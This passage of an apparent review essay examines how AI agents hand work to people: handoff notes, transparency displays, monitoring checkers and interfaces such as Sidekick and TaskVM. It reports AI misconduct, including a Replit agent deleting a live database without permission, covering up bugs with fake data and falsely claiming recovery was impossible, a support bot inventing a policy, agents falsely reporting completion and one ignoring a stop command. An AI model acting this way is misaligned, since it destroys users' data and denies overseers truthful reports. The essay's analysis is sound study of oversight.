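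Reversing a duplicate also doesn't erase its effects. The customer may have spent the money, and she will still have received two puzzling emails. Li therefore counts a duplicate as a duplicate even if the agent later reverses it. A handoff note should name the compensating action, who may take it and what it would leave unrepaired, not just that the original action can be undone.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues tested whether advice helps an agent choose between checking, waiting, retrying, compensating and handing off. They gave two fairly small models simulated tasks with unclear results. Each model saw the available evidence and chose an action, with or without a recommendation from a planning program. In both conditions, a separate check blocked any action that might cause harm in a case the evidence hadn't ruled out.

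| | Evidence only | Evidence and advice |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with proven safe completion | 9 of 58 | 30 of 58 |
| Actions proposed | 399 | 272 |
| Unsafe proposals blocked | 317 | 123 |
| False claims of completion | 218 | 76 |

A task counted as complete only if the goal was met in every situation consistent with the evidence. By this standard, the shop's job isn't complete while nobody knows what happened to customer 11, even if she has her money.

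The planner's advice clearly helped these two models, but the planner knew every way each request could turn out, including how retries might go, which no shop could know. The gains came from eight of the 19 kinds of task, and the other 11 showed no overall difference. In a separate test without language models, simple fixed rules completed as many tasks as the planner, 28 of 37. The models may therefore have needed only a good rule, such as never to retry without a valid key, but the study didn't test this.

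Some tasks could not be finished safely, and the planner and the fixed rules each handed off six of the 37. The simulation ended at the handoff, so it doesn't show whether a person could have used what she received.

### What a missing record costs the next agent

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured the effect of different handoff notes. "Handoff debt" is their term for the extra work a successor has to do because its predecessor left too little information.

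The researchers took 75 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with tests that show whether a solution works. A first agent, running on the model Qwen, started each task. The researchers interrupted it at up to three points: after its first change to the program, after its first test result, and after its first change following a failed test. Only 31 tasks reached the third point, so there were 181 interruption points in total.

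At each point they froze the files and had another agent continue from them. It received one of four kinds of handoff:

- the files alone;
- the files and the raw trace, a complete record of the first agent's actions and their results;
- the files and a summary in ordinary prose;
- the files and a structured note with fixed fields.

Software filled in some fields of the structured note, such as the changed files and the latest test result, from the logs. The first agent's model wrote the rest, including what remained uncertain, what might need reversing and what to do next. Three models served as successors, so there were 181 × 4 × 3 = 2,172 runs.

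The table gives the share of tasks solved and the median number of steps. A step is either an action by the agent or a result it got back.

| Successor | Files alone | Raw trace | Summary | Structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4%, 99 steps | 52.5%, 41 steps | 51.4%, 53 steps | 50.8%, 55 steps |
| Gemma | 42.5%, 49 steps | 49.2%, 21 steps | 44.2%, 33 steps | 43.6%, 39 steps |
| Devstral | 34.3%, 175 steps | 49.2%, 73 steps | 43.6%, 123 steps | 44.8%, 125 steps |

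Any record of the earlier work cut the median number of steps by 20 to 59%. It also cut the total number of tokens (short pieces of text) the successor processed by 42 to 63%. Without a record, successors had to repeat tests and work out why files had changed.

The savings held up in two further checks. In one, KC and Budathoki repeated the takeover three times at 40 of the points. In the other, each of the three models also took the role of the first agent, which gave 6,120 runs. The weakest result was for Gemma with structured notes, where comparing each run with the matching run on the files alone showed a saving of between 1 and 18% in steps.

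The gains in solved tasks were smaller and less even. The raw trace raised the share of tasks solved by 6 to 15 percentage points for all three models. Summaries and structured notes clearly helped only Devstral, while the gains for Qwen and Gemma could be due to chance.

Part of the gain came from preserving finished work. At 61 of the 181 points, the first agent had already solved the problem when the researchers interrupted it. Devstral left 77% of these solutions working when given only the files, compared with 93 to 98% when it also had a record. At the 110 points where work remained, the three models solved 14 to 24% with the files alone and 24 to 28% with the record that worked best for each. Gemma did slightly worse with either kind of note than with none, by one or two tasks.

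### The whole trace or a short note?

The raw trace saved the most steps and usually gave the best results, but it is long. The successor's first prompt had a median length of 87,000 characters with the trace and about 10,000 with either kind of note. The files-only prompt was about 7,000 characters, mostly the task itself, so the notes added only about 3,000. These figures don't include the work of writing the notes.

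A language model can process 87,000 characters in seconds. A person reading them like ordinary prose, at 240 words a minute, would need about an hour, while 10,000 characters would take about seven minutes. The trace's advantage may therefore disappear when a person takes over.

However, KC and Budathoki found that some short notes described the work in general but left out an exact test command or a warning that mattered for the next change. In one task, only the successor with the raw trace succeeded. In another, only the one with the structured note did, because the note identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubtful part of the first agent's solution. Some successors also relied too heavily on the first agent's interpretation and continued with an approach that didn't work.

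*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at whether the receiving model gets the state of the work right. It uses 739 invented tasks to check whether the model keeps to earlier decisions, uses updated facts and takes account of finished actions. The table shows how often GPT-5.4, the model tested most fully, met every requirement of a task.

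| What GPT-5.4 received | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|
| Prose summary | 42.8% |
| Latest part of the conversation | 44.7% |
| Structured record of the work state | 52.1% |
| Full history | 57.9% |
| The correct current state, stated outright | 85.3% |

The structured record did better than a prose summary with the same length limit. Some summaries had been cut short to fit, but the record still did better when the summary was uncut, by a smaller margin. KC and Budathoki found little difference between the two formats, perhaps because their tests checked only whether the final program worked.

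The most useful comparison is between the last two rows. The model could work out the current state from the full history, but it often got something wrong, so a log can't replace a statement of how things stand now. The researchers supplied the correct answers in the last row, which isn't a realistic option, but the result shows how much a receiver could gain from an accurate statement. Software should therefore fill in as much of that statement as possible from confirmed records.

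Even a correct record doesn't guarantee a correct next step. In 19 of these tasks, the record explicitly showed that the previous agent had already updated a customer's address. The receiving agent repeated the update in two of 114 runs across six models. Repeating an address update does no harm, but the same rate would be worrying for refunds. A key would prevent the repeat even when the receiver overlooks the record.

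### What a test with people would need

All the successors in these experiments were models, so the results can't show how much a note helps a person. Steps and tokens don't measure human effort, and a person may skim a note or doubt it in ways a model doesn't. A person may also know things that aren't in any record, for example that customer 31 is the owner's sister.

*Handoff Debt* also doesn't cover uncertain outcomes. All the work was in files that the researchers could freeze and copy, and no agent had sent anything to the outside world. A successor could therefore repeat a test freely, but the manager can't repeat a refund to see what happens.

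A human version of the study could keep the same design, with people taking over the same interrupted work and each getting one of the four kinds of handoff note at random. But people remember tasks they have worked on, so no one could repeat a task with a different note. Covering all 181 points with all four kinds of note would take 724 takeovers. If each lasted an hour and each person did four, the study would need 181 programmers. A smaller study could use fewer points and have everyone work with all four kinds of note, each on a different task.

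A test of handoff notes would have to measure how long people take to make their first correct move and to finish, what work they repeat or break, and whether, before starting, they can say what is done, pending and uncertain. Some notes should contain a planted error, to show whether readers check what they are told. The test should also measure the effort of writing the notes, particularly if a person has to correct them.

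At least some tasks should have effects outside the computer, such as refunds in a simulated payment system where a few requests time out. The researchers could then count duplicate and missed refunds, which matter more to a shop than how quickly its manager gets started.

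## What explanation does the person taking over need?

A good handoff note tells the next person the current state of the work, but it may not explain how the work got there or what the agent expected to happen next. Suppose the tenant comes back to her laptop and finds that her agent stopped at 10:40. The record correctly shows a £140 van from a firm called Bright, with the deposit paid and a confirmation attached. But that morning the agent had told her it would book a cheaper van from another firm, Archer. She may well cancel Bright's van, go to Archer's website, and then find that Archer has nothing left for that day.

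To avoid this mistake, she needs to know why the agent chose Bright. She also needs to know why it stopped, because an expired login, a spending limit and an unanswered question each require a different next step. If the agent expected Bright to ring before noon to check the address, she has to answer the phone. The note also has to show that the plan changed, because a record of the current booking looks the same whether or not she agreed to it.

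### Goals, reasons and predictions

Chen, Procci and colleagues, working with the US Army Research Laboratory, developed a model of what a machine should show the person supervising it (*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, 2014). The model's levels describe what the display has to provide. They are based partly on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which describe what a person knows.

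| Level | What the display shows | What the tenant might read |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and actions | The machine's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | The agent has booked a van from Bright for the 2nd. It plans to redirect the post next. |
| Reasoning | Why it proposes these actions, and which constraints it considered | Archer had no van on the 2nd, and Bright was the cheapest firm left. |
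| Outcomes | What it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain the prediction is | Bright should ring before noon. If nobody answers, it will probably release the van. |

Each level in Endsley's theory builds on the one before, but a display can leave out a level of this model and still be useful. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator with very little time may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome.

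They expected extra information to make more work for the operator, who has to read it. They did not expect it to always raise trust, because a display that shows a machine is unreliable should make people trust the machine less. They aimed for calibrated trust, meaning that people rely on a machine as much as its performance justifies.

Their list of ways to use automation includes the case where an operator rightly overrules a mistaken machine and then makes a mistake of her own. If the agent has booked too small a van, the tenant is right to step in, but it doesn't help if she books a bigger one for the wrong day. She needs to know when to distrust the agent, and she also needs the facts it had collected about the job.

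The model describes a machine that is still working. For a handoff, the display also has to show why the machine stopped and how the plan has changed since the person last looked.

### What the experiments found

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes one test of the model, which used a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched for threats while monitoring the robot on a display, and each participant used four versions of the display. The first showed the robot's surroundings, resources and current goal. The second added the main reason for its actions, such as saving time. The third added predictions, such as when it would arrive, and the fourth also marked how uncertain the information was.

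Participants predicted the robot's future state better when the display included predictions. They also understood the robot's reasoning better than with the display that gave only the reason. Perhaps people find a reason easier to follow when they know what result the machine is trying to achieve. The difference was modest, accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores. The uncertainty markings brought no further benefit, and participants' workload didn't differ between the versions.

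The same review reports that performance and trust both rose as a planning agent became more transparent. It also summarises a study by Helldin and colleagues (2014), in which people who were shown the sensors' accuracy and uncertainty classified more targets correctly, but took longer and had a higher workload.

More explanation can also do harm. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016), people guided a convoy with help from an agent that recommended route changes and was right about two-thirds of the time. People who saw the agent's reasons did better than those who saw none, and were less inclined to accept bad advice. When the agent gave still more detail about its reasoning, people did worse and were again more inclined to accept bad advice.

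Several of these experiments come from the group that proposed the model. On balance, the experiments support showing reasons and predictions, in moderation, to people supervising a machine. They don't test whether the same information lets someone finish the machine's work after it stops.

### A second agent that writes the summary

An agent stuck in a loop may not notice that it should stop, let alone explain why. *Agentic Metacognition* therefore proposes a second, smaller agent that watches the first and hands the task to a person when it expects a failure. It does this when the first agent repeats an action too often (for example, by sending an identical request more than three times), when a step takes unusually long, or when a task looks too complex or risky. The second agent then writes a summary for the person.

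In the paper's test, an agent without a monitor succeeded in 388 of 512 runs (76%), and one with a monitor succeeded in 432 of 517 (84%), about 40 more than expected at the unmonitored agent's rate. Handoffs to a person explain almost none of this gain, because the monitored agent made only three and only one ended in success.

The 517 monitored runs took 0.06 seconds in total, which is too short for a language model to write a summary or for a person to read one. The runs were probably a simulation, unless the timer left those steps out. The test covered only one kind of failure, which the paper had defined in advance, and it did not measure whether the summary helped anyone. The paper proposes user studies as future work.

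Even a well-written summary of this kind may explain less than it seems to. "The agent sent the same request four times" explains to the tenant why the monitor stepped in, but not why the van company's website kept rejecting the request. The proposal is still worth testing, because a separate program can report that an agent is stuck even when the agent reports no problems.

### What to show first

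People in a hurry may stop reading at any point, so a handoff display should begin with whatever would cost them most to miss. For most handoffs, this suggests the following order:

1. the decision the person has to make now, and its deadline;
2. what has changed from the plan she knows;
3. the reasons;
4. the full record, if she asks for it.

The deadline comes first because it determines how much of the rest she has time to read. Changes come before reasons because she will act on the old plan until she learns that it has changed. She also won't make much sense of a reason for choosing Bright if she thinks the agent booked Archer.

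The record comes last because few people can find what they need in it quickly. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15 users of generative AI tools and observed three experts working with agents that operate a computer through its screen. After a long wait, people often had to scroll through logs or chat histories to work out what had happened. One participant described scanning the high-level explanation before the detailed edits, which is roughly the order proposed here. This evidence is thin, so it helps to try the order on two very different handoffs.

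In the first case, the tenant's bank notifies her at 11:50 that £900 is about to go to Bright, and she presses the stop button. The screen should begin with "A payment of £900 leaves your account at 12:00. You can cancel it in your bank's app until then." It should then show what changed: "You had approved a deposit of £90." The reason for the change, a discount Bright offered for paying in full, can wait until she has cancelled the payment.

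The order works here with one adjustment. The agent may not know why the tenant stopped it, so it can't be sure what decision she is facing. After an emergency stop, the first line should therefore list whatever is still under way and how long she has to stop it.

The cause belongs in the first line of a handover message when it determines the safe response. The pilots of Air France 447 needed to know immediately that their speed readings disagreed, because the correct procedure depended on it. A message that began with the decision and left the cause for later would have helped them little.

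In the second handoff, the agent asks a routine question at 2 pm: "Bright's van at 9 am for £140, or Carter's at 3 pm for £110? Both firms will hold their vans until 6 pm today." Then it reports that Archer is full, and that the landlord wants the keys by 5 pm on the day of the move, so Carter's van would leave her two hours to load and clean. She has time to read all this, but if the two answer buttons are right beside the question, she may choose the cheaper van before she reads about the keys. For a routine question, the buttons should come after the reasons.

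The agent also influences the tenant by deciding what to ask. If it has the wrong moving date, asking her to choose between two vans will distract her from the mistake. The agent should therefore state its assumptions in the question, in this case that she is moving on the 2nd.

### When the failed agent writes the explanation

A well-ordered explanation can still be false, and the agent that failed often writes it. This happened after a Replit coding agent deleted a company's live database in July 2025.

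Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for software businesses, was building an app by telling Replit's AI agent what he wanted. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates the first serious trouble to 17 July, when he posted that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and reports. By the next day he had posted that it had deleted the database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles.

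In messages Lemkin published, the agent admitted the deletion and named the command it had run, but told him he couldn't get the data back. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he then posted, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, which presumably means he started the rollback himself.

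| What the agent reported | What proved true |
|---|---|
| It had deleted the live database without permission. | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted the data and called this unacceptable. |
| A rollback could not restore the database. | The rollback worked. |
| It had destroyed every version of the database. | At least one version survived, since Lemkin recovered the data. |
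| It had "panicked". | Nobody can check this. |

Replit's own documentation could have corrected the agent. The Stack quotes a passage from the time saying that a rollback also reverses database changes. But Masad wrote in a post, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), that the agent had no access to the proper internal documentation.

Lemkin accused the agent of lying. Missing documentation is a simpler explanation for its false statement about recovery, and Fortune mentions that he considered this too. The effect on someone taking over is the same either way. The false statement came with a frank and accurate admission of fault, which may well have made it more believable. If Lemkin had believed the statement, he might have spent days rebuilding data that he could restore with a rollback.

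The agent's explanation of why it deleted the data was not much use either. Tom's Hardware notes that the agent made the admission when Lemkin pushed it, and a language model pressed to account for a disaster may well write what a remorseful person would. SaaStr later identified a fixable cause, which was that Replit used the same database for testing changes and for live customer data, so a command run during development could destroy the live records. Masad announced that Replit would separate the two and make the agent search the documentation.

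Outsiders can't reconstruct the whole incident, because Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, as The Stack points out.

Replit has since changed what a rollback does. According to its current documentation, a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default, and users restore live data through a separate function. Someone who learned from Lemkin's case that a rollback restores everything would now also be wrong. A handoff note should therefore base its claims about what can be undone on the current documentation or, better, on a trial restore to a separate copy.

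Assuming that agents always overstate the damage would be just as risky. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list while trying out a booking service. The agent reported that it couldn't restore the person's place, and nothing in their account contradicts this.

They also describe agents that made up explanations. When customers of the programming tool Cursor complained about a login bug, its AI support agent told them it was expected behaviour under a policy that limited each account to one device. No such policy existed. Snapchat's My AI told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. Either answer would sound reasonable to someone who couldn't check it.

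### Does the stated reasoning match the real influence?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *Agentic Metacognition* treats this text as evidence of how the agent works. Researchers at Anthropic tested that assumption in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so an honest account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint.

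Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not show that an explanation is complete. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached a more favourable conclusion in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It made the hints harder to use, so that the models had to work through them in writing, and their written reasoning then nearly always showed that they were using the hints. The two results are compatible because a model can leave out an influence that needs no working out, but cannot easily leave out a long calculation that it has to write down to finish.

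For the person taking over, the reasoning an agent wrote during a complicated step is probably better evidence than its later answer to "Why did you do that?", which may be only a plausible story that fits the log. But an agent's choice between two similar vans may depend on something simple that never appears in its reasoning, such as which firm came first in the search results.

Li's simulations showed that agents can also report results falsely. A payment company's records can correct those reports, but no outside record shows why an agent preferred one van to another.

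The agent should therefore give the tenant reasons she can check. "Archer had no van on the 2nd" is useful even if something else also influenced the agent, because she can ask Archer. She can't check "Bright seemed more reliable" unless the agent adds what it relied on, such as customer reviews.

### Links, a separate checker and labels

Linking each claim to its evidence addresses a common problem. In 224 of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, users couldn't tell where information came from or whether a human had checked it. But references are easy to invent. A report that Deloitte sold to an Australian government department for A$440,000 contained made-up academic references, which an academic outside the firm discovered only after publication. The agent's software, not the model, should therefore create each link from the logged page or reply. The reader still has to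 open the link and decide whether the source supports the claim.

A separate checker can catch some errors before they reach the summary. In Sidekick, a second AI model compares screenshots from before and after each action and judges whether the result fits the user's request or the agent's current subgoal. A small window turns from green to yellow, orange and then red as consecutive errors add up, and Sidekick pauses the agent after more than eight in a row.

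This should work reasonably well for an agent that keeps clicking a button that does nothing. It would not have protected Lemkin's database, which a single command destroyed. The checker also checks only what is on the screen, and a payment can fail without any sign there. Its summary is not fully independent of the agent either, because Sidekick writes it from the agent's own messages as well as the screenshots and the list of actions. A false statement in those messages could end up in the summary.

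Labels can show which claims the agent observed and which it inferred. With such labels, the message to Lemkin might have read:

> **Observed:** The command ran, and the database is now empty.
> **Inferred:** A rollback will not restore it. The agent has not tried one or read the rollback documentation.

He would have known from the second line what to try next. But if the agent chooses the labels, they are only more of its own claims. Software could reserve "observed" for statements that match a recorded result and label everything else "inferred" by default.

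Even an observed fact can mislead. The payment company's list did not show customer 11's refund, but the money may have been on its way. Many of the most useful parts of an explanation, such as what will probably happen if nobody answers the phone, are always inferences, so the tenant can't ignore everything labeled as one.

### Do explanations make people too trusting?

Critics object that a fluent explanation makes people rely on an AI system more without understanding it better. They can cite *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), in which Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice made people more accurate. Adding explanations made them no more accurate than showing the AI's confidence did, and it made them more likely to accept the advice whether it was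 right or wrong.

The robot experiment gives the critics less support. Participants' trust was highest with the display that gave reasons and predictions, but their understanding had improved too. The review doesn't show whether the extra trust was justified, so some of it may have been excessive.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five experiments in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. The explanation helped little when checking it took about as much effort as solving the maze.

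These results suggest that the objection is right about explanations that mainly argue for an answer, but much weaker against those that make the answer easier to check. Both studies used short tasks with a correct answer, so the effect may be smaller in a house move, where the tenant may not know for days whether she chose well.

This difference affects how an agent should justify its choice of van. A paragraph on why Bright offers the best overall value is easier to accept than to verify. A link to Archer's calendar, which shows no vans free on the 2nd, takes a few seconds to check, and the person could also notice if the agent looked at the wrong month.

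## Do handoff interfaces restore understanding?

An explanation works if the reader then knows enough to continue the job. Designers often just ask users whether an interface helped, but situation awareness researchers have stricter tests that compare what people believe with what is true.

### Measuring what people know

The best-known test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed for simulated flights. The experimenter freezes the simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks the pilot about the situation. The questions cover all three of Endsley's levels, so the pilot may have to give the current altitude, say whether another aircraft is a threat, and predict where it will be in a minute. The experimenter checks the answers against the simulator's records.

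The tenant who is moving house could similarly be asked which firm is sending the van, whether the booking fits her moving date, and what will happen if nobody answers the phone before noon. Hiding her screen would make the test harder than her real task, because she can normally look things up. A fairer test would leave the screen on and time her answers.

Asking people to predict the agent's next action tests their mental model more directly. Participants in the robot experiment described earlier made such predictions. Predictions about a software agent are harder to mark because the agent may act differently on another run. An experimenter could restart the agent 20 times from the same checkpoint and count how often it does what the tenant predicted.

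Researchers can also measure how long the person takes to make her first correct action during a takeover. Resumption lag measures the time to her first action of any kind, so she would score well on it if she quickly cancelled the wrong van.

The overconfidence gap shows whether people know how much they know:

gap = average stated confidence − share of answers that are right.

If the tenant is 90% sure of each of ten answers and gets six right, her gap is 30 percentage points. The gap matters at a handoff because she will probably check the facts she doubts and act on those she feels sure of. But a small gap doesn't mean she understands the work, because someone who is 20% sure of each answer and gets 20% right has no gap but knows very little.

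Studies of agent interfaces rely heavily on ratings, such as how much people trust the system or feel in control of it, but people can't rate their awareness of something they missed. *Morae* (2025) describes a field study in which blind and low-vision people used an agent to operate websites. The agent often picked one of several suitable options without asking, and in 95% of these situations the participants never realised there was a choice. They might still have rated their own control highly, because they didn't know what the agent had decided for them.

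### Catching an agent's mistakes with Sidekick

The Sidekick prototype has been through one of the more demanding user tests. Chang and colleagues designed it for people who do other work while an agent operates a computer. Its window stays on top of that work, changes colour as the agent's errors add up, and shows a one-sentence summary and a small picture of the agent's screen.

When the user returns to the agent's task, Sidekick pauses the agent, which keeps it from changing anything while the user catches up. Sidekick then replays what the agent did. A voice describes the completed steps while screenshots show where the agent clicked and typed. Afterwards, colours on the screen distinguish recent changes from older ones.

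In the experiment, 30 people solved arithmetic problems while an agent copied students' marks into a spreadsheet. The researchers had instructed the agent to fill each column of 16 marks and then introduce two errors. A correct mark earned 3 points, a wrong one lost 12, and a correct arithmetic answer earned 1. Each person did eight sessions of eight minutes, two without an agent and two with each of three interfaces. One interface was an ordinary chat, and another added a small window with text summaries whose colour never changed.

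| Average per session | Chat | Chat with text window | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 148.3 | 138.9 | 162.6 |
| Spreadsheet score | 78.9 | 68.9 | 98.4 |
| Spreadsheet errors | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Switches between tasks | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Seconds spent monitoring per switch | 12.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 |

People ended up with about half as many errors with Sidekick as with chat, a difference of 1.2 errors. They didn't check on the agent significantly more often or for longer, or score significantly differently on arithmetic. Turning a wrong mark into a right one is worth 15 points, so the difference in errors accounts for 18 points of Sidekick's 19.5-point advantage on the spreadsheet.

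The total scores are less clear. Sidekick did significantly better than the text window, but its advantage over chat could be due to chance (p = 0.079). The text window didn't do significantly better than having no agent. One participant said its unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine", so a status display can reassure people when they should be checking.

The number of errors differed between the three interfaces, but participants' trust in the system and their confidence hardly did, so trust ratings alone would not have shown that Sidekick made a difference.

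Chang and colleagues conclude that Sidekick made people more aware of the agent's progress and errors. The error counts partly support this, but participants could correct a mark by comparing it with the reference table, without understanding anything else about the agent's work. The rest of the evidence comes from ratings and interviews. Participants answered no factual questions about what the agent had done or would do next.

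The experiment also can't show which of Sidekick's features helped. In interviews, 21 participants praised the colours. But the window turns yellow only after more than three errors in a row, so two scattered wrong marks probably wouldn't have turned it yellow. The replay, the summaries or people's own checks may have exposed the planted errors.

The sessions were also short, so there was little to replay after eight minutes. A narrated replay of an hour's work could take longer than most people would listen. Chang and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, summaries that begin with the most important results and let people open the details.

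### TaskVM's three columns

A replay shows a person what the agent did, but she may care more about what is different now. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Task-State Governance* that interfaces for agents focus too much on the agent's plan and too little on the changes users are left with. Their prototype, TaskVM, lets people supervise the facts in their applications.

The interface has three columns. "Desired" lists the values the agent should bring about, "preserve" lists the facts it must not change, and "observed" shows what the applications currently display. The tenant's screen might look like this.

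| Fact | Desired | Preserve | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the electricity contract | The 2nd | – | The 30th |
| Van from Bright | – | The 2nd, £140 | The 2nd, £140 |
| Start of post redirection | The 2nd | – | Not set |

She can see at once that the electricity and the post still need attention. If she edits a desired value, the observed value stays the same until a new screenshot shows the application has changed. If someone else changes a value in the meantime, TaskVM reports a conflict and lets her choose which value to keep.

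The "preserve" column covers what should stay unchanged, which a list of completed steps easily leaves out. An agent might move the electricity date correctly but cancel the van by accident, and a person who checks only whether the agent reached its goal would miss the mistake.

TaskVM uses a separate call to a language model to check that a task is complete, rather than accepting the agent's own report. The checker looks at new screenshots without seeing the agent's reasoning. It verifies that the desired values are present and that the values meant to be preserved haven't changed. It also looks for evidence that the agent made the change, so that something that was already true doesn't count as the agent's work.

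TaskVM's checker is only partly independent of the agent, because both ran on the same model in the tests. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the separate parts of the system may make related mistakes. Like Sidekick's checker, it has access only to what is on the screen, so it could miss that an airline hasn't processed a refund if the booking page already shows the new date.

TaskVM also labels each action according to what can be done about it later:

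- **Reversible:** the user can undo it completely, for example by clearing a draft.
- **Compensatable:** a compensating action can offset it, for example a message that corrects an earlier one.
- **Irreversible:** nothing can restore what was there before, for example after a final payment.

Before a rollback, TaskVM previews which steps it can restore and which effects will remain. Jason Lemkin's Replit agent told him that a rollback could not restore his database. A preview like TaskVM's would have helped him, but only if its labels were right.

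If the user pauses the agent and edits the goal, TaskVM discards any action the agent was still preparing under the old goal, so that action can't run after the edit.

In an automated test with 36 tasks, TaskVM met every requirement in 21. The same model did so in 18 when it acted directly and in 17 when it made a plan first. The gain was modest, and TaskVM took more than twice as long as acting directly. TaskVM restored an earlier state in four of the six trials that called for it, while the other two versions had no way to do so. All three versions failed all three tasks built around an irreversible action.

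### Felt control and shown control

Yang and colleagues then compared TaskVM with a chat beside a video of the agent's screen. Each of the 37 participants used both. They all watched recorded runs, so chance variation in the agent's performance couldn't favor either interface.

Something changed during each task, and the participant had to step in. For example, the agent was looking for a social media post to like when the experimenter announced that it should like a different one. The feed also contained a similar post as a decoy. The researchers scored whether the participant's intervention led to the right result.

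| Measure | TaskVM | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Rated control over recovery, 1 to 7 | 5.56 | 4.63 |
| Rated trust, 1 to 7 | 5.54 | 4.36 |
| Successful interventions by the end of the task | 18 of 35 | 18 of 35 |
| Median time to intervene | 85 seconds | 66 seconds |
| Factual questions answered correctly | 56 of 66 | 44 of 60 |
| Average confidence in a set of three answers | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| Sets with all three answers correct | 12 of 21 | 9 of 20 |
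| Overconfidence gap | 13.2 points | 25.8 points |

Participants felt more in control with TaskVM, a statistically significant difference. But their interventions succeeded equally often with both interfaces, in 51.4% of the attempts researchers could score. They also took longer with TaskVM, though this could be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues treat the equal success rates as a check on the experiment's design, showing that neither interface gave people easier opportunities to step in. They also warn that a recording can't show how well either interface would work with a live agent.

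The warning is fair, but the success rate is also the study's most direct measure of control, because the recording fixed the agent's actions while participants could still intervene well or badly. It shows no evidence that TaskVM helped. However, the study had too few participants to rule out a benefit, and the results are consistent with a true difference of roughly 30 percentage points in either direction.

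If the few unscored attempts are counted as failures, 18 people succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with chat, one with neither, and nobody with both. These individual results are odder than the averages, because if success with one interface were unrelated to success with the other, we would expect about nine people to succeed with both and about ten with neither.

Yang and colleagues attribute success to how each person intervened, but people who were simply better at intervening should have succeeded in both attempts. Something else that differed between a participant's two attempts, such as the task or its place in the order, seems more likely to have decided most of the results. If so, the success rates are weak evidence about either interface.

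Participants also rolled work back more often with TaskVM, where 11 people did so a total of 17 times, than with chat, where two people did so a total of four times. Thirteen of the 17 TaskVM rollbacks came in tasks where participants had not been asked to roll anything back. People evidently use a rollback button when they can see one, but these counts don't show whether rolling back was a good idea or whether participants knew what it would undo.

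A pause button, a preview and a list of facts can reasonably make a person feel more in control. But she demonstrates control only when she chooses the right action and it has the effect she wanted. The OpenClaw user presumably felt in control of her inbox until she told the agent to stop and it kept deleting emails.

TaskVM seems to halve the overconfidence gap, but this is limited evidence that it improves understanding. Stated confidence was nearly the same with both interfaces, so the difference comes from accuracy, which was measured from about 20 sets of answers for each. Only eight people answered questions with both interfaces. Three did better with TaskVM, two did better with chat, and three did equally well. Yang and colleagues therefore don't claim to have shown that TaskVM improves understanding.

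The size of the gap also depends on the scoring. Participants gave one confidence rating for three questions, and the researchers compared it with how often all three answers were right. But a participant who answered "70%" may have expected to get about 70% of the questions right. By that measure, people using chat were well calibrated, with 73% of their answers correct, while those using TaskVM were underconfident, with 85% correct. A separate confidence rating for each question would have avoided this ambiguity.

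Fourteen participants later came back to give a live agent tasks of their own. None mentioned difficulty understanding the state of the applications or any loss of control. This is weak evidence, because nobody tested their understanding and because the participants who returned had found TaskVM much less work than chat in the main study, while those who didn't return had found almost no difference on average.

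### Letting the person make the choice

There is less to explain at a handoff if the person made the important choices herself. Morae, the agent that came out of the field study with blind and low-vision users, has its model check at each step whether the request is incomplete or matches several options on the page. If so, Morae collects enough details for the user to decide, then pauses and shows the options as buttons or fields.

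Ten blind and low-vision people tried nine tasks with Morae, with the older web agent it is based on, and with OpenAI's Operator. They completed an average of 5.5 tasks with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with the older agent. With Morae, more of their choices matched their preferences. They also rated their awareness of the agent's actions and results higher, though these ratings have the weakness found in the field study. But they took longer with Morae, at 129 seconds compared with 87 and 56 for the other two agents.

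Pausing at the right moment is hard for an agent. In a separate automated test, Morae paused at the right step in about 70% of the cases that needed a pause, and about 40% of its pauses were unnecessary or too early. The underlying model, GPT-4o, paused at the right step in only 19% of the cases when it was simply instructed to pause whenever the user's preference was unclear. Newer models may do better.

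Morae can reduce how much a person has to learn when taking over, but it can't replace a good handoff. In the field study, the original agent reported completing 484 tasks but had completed only 189 of them. Unclear requests accounted for 182 of the 295 false reports. The other 113 were plain failures, which asking about the user's preferences would not have prevented.

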